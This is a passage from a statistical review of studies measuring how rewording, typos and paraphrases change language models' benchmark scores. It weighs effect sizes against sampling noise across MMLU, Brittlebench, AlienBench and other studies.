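Kostić and colleagues found that synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 7.7 points on average, and grammatical changes lowered it by 1.6. With 15,858 questions, the synonym result can't be sampling noise. For a model that lost 7 points, the McNemar statistic would be at least 78 even if every answer had switched between right and wrong, and the significance threshold is 3.84. The study ran 138 McNemar tests, one for each combination of model, benchmark and type of change. The large MMLU drops would remain significant after any correction for multiple testing, but many of the weaker results on the other benchmarks would not.

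However, the synonyms may not have preserved the meaning. In the paper's own example, about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the original is the name of a theory, so a model that knows the theory could reasonably be less likely to choose the reworded option. *Brittlebench* also paraphrased questions by replacing words, and Llama-3.3-70B lost only 0.8 points on average over its six benchmarks, compared with 9.3 points on the rewritten MMLU. The benchmarks differ, but the MMLU rewriting most likely damaged more of the questions.

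**Typos and paraphrases.** *Brittlebench* reports the largest drop within each group of changes, which is again a worst case. A group with no real effect would still show a small drop from noise. When every change helped, the study reports a drop of zero, so the 2 to 3 points that Llama-3.1-8B gained from paraphrasing appear in the main results as 0.00. For most other models, the paraphrase drops were at most 1.2 points, which is too small to interpret without reruns. Typos lowered accuracy by 4 to 9 points for every model, well above any plausible noise, though the default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo.

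GPT-5's average score over six benchmarks fell by 3.6 to 9.3 points under each of the 12 changes that did more than pad the ends of the prompt. Putting spaces around punctuation lowered its average by 3.7 points but lowered no other model's by more than 1.1. Random draws can hardly move an average over six benchmarks that far. A difference between runs could do so, for example if the model was updated or a setting changed after the baseline run. Rerunning the unchanged questions would have revealed such a difference.

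*Brittlebench* also estimates that rewording accounts for about half of the variance in right and wrong answers for most open models. This estimate is an upper bound because it includes sampling noise, and it can be very loose. If wording had no effect and difficulty were spread evenly across questions, sampling noise alone would put two thirds of the variance in the "prompt" part. The study assumes that answers are nearly deterministic, which would make the noise much smaller, but it didn't measure the noise.

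**Opinion questions.** Alhetelah and Ahmad found that about 90% of a model's answers matched its most common answer to the same question. A model that tossed a coin for each of five wordings would average 69%, so the measure's useful range is roughly 69% to 100%. Answers can vary between runs even at temperature 0, as *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) also notes, but short verdicts usually stay the same, so most of the disagreement probably comes from the paraphrases.

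The paper's comparison between models is less convincing. It uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, and takes the lower values for LLaMA 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.31) as evidence that they are more sensitive than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.67). Like mutual information, kappa falls when a model nearly always gives the same answer. Two models that each change 10% of their answers would have a kappa of 0.80 if they said "yes" half the time, and 0.44 if they said it 90% of the time. Some paraphrases also change what is being asked. "Would it be fair to make university education accessible without financial burden?" is easier to agree with than a question about whether it should be free.

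In *AlienBench*, models describe a creature from another planet, and the score is how many of ten features differ from those of Earth animals. The paper reports the standard deviation of 30 draws for the original prompt, which can be used to estimate the sampling noise. If a rewording had no effect and its answers varied as much as the original's, noise alone would move a model's average score up or down by 0.49 points, on average across the ten models.

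| Rewording | Average change, ignoring sign |
|---|---|
| "Describe, in detail, a creature that lives on another planet." | 0.49 |
| "Envision a creature found on an alien world…" | 0.67 |
| "Think of a creature that comes from an alien planet…" | 0.95 |
| "Imagine a living being that evolved on a planet other than Earth…" | 1.40 |
| "Picture an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth…" | 2.38 |

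The change in the top row is what noise would produce. The "organism" and "living being" wordings each raised the scores of all ten models. "Organism" changes the request most, since a fungus or a microbe is an organism but would not usually be called a creature.

The paper counts two rankings as consistent if their correlation is at least 0.9, which is probably too strict with only ten answers per prompt. Judging by the published standard deviations, two batches of ten answers to the identical prompt would produce rankings that correlate at only about 0.85. The paper's permutation test checks whether two rankings are completely unrelated, so it doesn't test whether rewording changed them.

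**Robots and coding agents.** The robot study measured sampling noise, which most of the others did not. It sent each model 300 combinations of recording and instruction ten times, unchanged. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across these repeats and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction. Squaring these figures suggests that noise makes up only about 3% of the variance between single answers to different paraphrases.

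The coding study is more useful because it separates the effect of a targeted edit from the effect of its wording. Instructions to consider several approaches, think deeply or be certain increased reasoning on every model, in every phrasing tested. Added text of the same length that didn't ask for more thought left reasoning at 0.96 to 1.05 times the baseline. The size of the increase depended on the phrasing, though. For the request to consider several approaches, reasoning ranged from 3.0 times the baseline with a concise version to 6.7 times with a verbose one.

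The medical reanalysis and the brand study, covered earlier, also had rerun baselines.

### Model size, task and type of change

Several studies report that larger models are no steadier, but the usual measures make such comparisons difficult. Kostić and colleagues found a strong positive correlation (0.84) between a model's size and the accuracy it lost on MMLU when synonyms replaced the original words. However, small models have less accuracy to lose. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7%, about what guessing gives on four options, and lost 0.9 points. As a share of the accuracy above 25%, the loss was 21% for the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and 17% for the one with 70 billion. For Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, it was between 18% and 20%. By this measure, larger models were about as steady as smaller ones, or slightly steadier. On the other two benchmarks, which cover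 reading comprehension and clinical guidelines, larger models lost fewer points.

Cao and colleagues found that the standard deviation across wordings rose from 13.3 points for the smallest Llama-2 model to 15.6 for the largest, which they interpreted as a lack of progress in robustness. But the average score also rose, from 19.5 to 29.2. A win-or-lose score varies more as its average moves from 0 towards 50%, and this alone predicts a 15% increase in the standard deviation, close to the 17% they observed.

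*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), an analysis of 132,000 prompt variations, reports that prompts with higher average performance are also more stable. When answers are scored right or wrong, some of that relation is automatic, because the score for a single answer varies much less at 95% accuracy than at 50%.

Among the newest models, *AlienBench* found no clear advantage in steadiness for proprietary models over open ones. Across the five rewordings, scores moved by an average of 1.06 points for proprietary models and 1.30 for open models. Noise alone would give about 0.37 and 0.61, so the excess is about the same for both groups. The steadiest models were GPT-6 Luna and Ministral 3 14B, which ranked at the bottom and top of the benchmark overall, respectively. Ten models and one creative task can't establish a trend, and no study here tests the same wordings on successive generations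 of one model family with enough draws.

Reasoning before answering seems to reduce prompt sensitivity only a little. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning first, its average loss from typos, missing words and extra spaces in *Brittlebench* fell from 2.8 to 2.4 points. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o with written reasoning solved 90% of 100 school mathematics problems, but only 70% after typos were added. That 20-point drop is well beyond sampling noise for 100 problems, but the 5-point drops that the paper also highlights are only about one standard error if the two sets of answers are independent.

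How much a prompt change lowers a model's score often depends more on the task than on the model. Word-level changes lowered Qwen-32B's score by 7.5 points on the multiple-choice benchmarks in *Brittlebench*. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they lowered it from 37.2% to 0.9% because the model copied the broken words into its code, which then failed to run. Adding characters such as quotation marks at the start and end of the prompt lowered Qwen-32B's score on school mathematics problems from 65% to 20%, but Llama-3.3-70B's only from 54% to 49%.

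Typos, missing words and stray characters have the largest well-supported effects, while rearranging a sentence or carefully paraphrasing it usually lowers scores by a point or two at most. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, found that many models say "yes" more often when a yes/no question is phrased to seek agreement, and that replacing a word with its antonym is especially likely to make answers inconsistent. Sampling noise doesn't consistently shift answers in one direction, so a net shift towards "yes" across many models is better evidence of a wording effect than a count of changed answers.

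Most studies test too few wordings to show which features of a wording matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) sorted 50 judging prompts by six features, such as length, choice of verb and how the prompt describes the judge's role. The features explained 26% to 48% of the variance in how well models agreed with one another, no more than random groupings of the prompts did. The study compared prompts within families of five paraphrases. Randomly splitting five values into two groups explains a quarter of their variance on average, and splitting them into three explains half.
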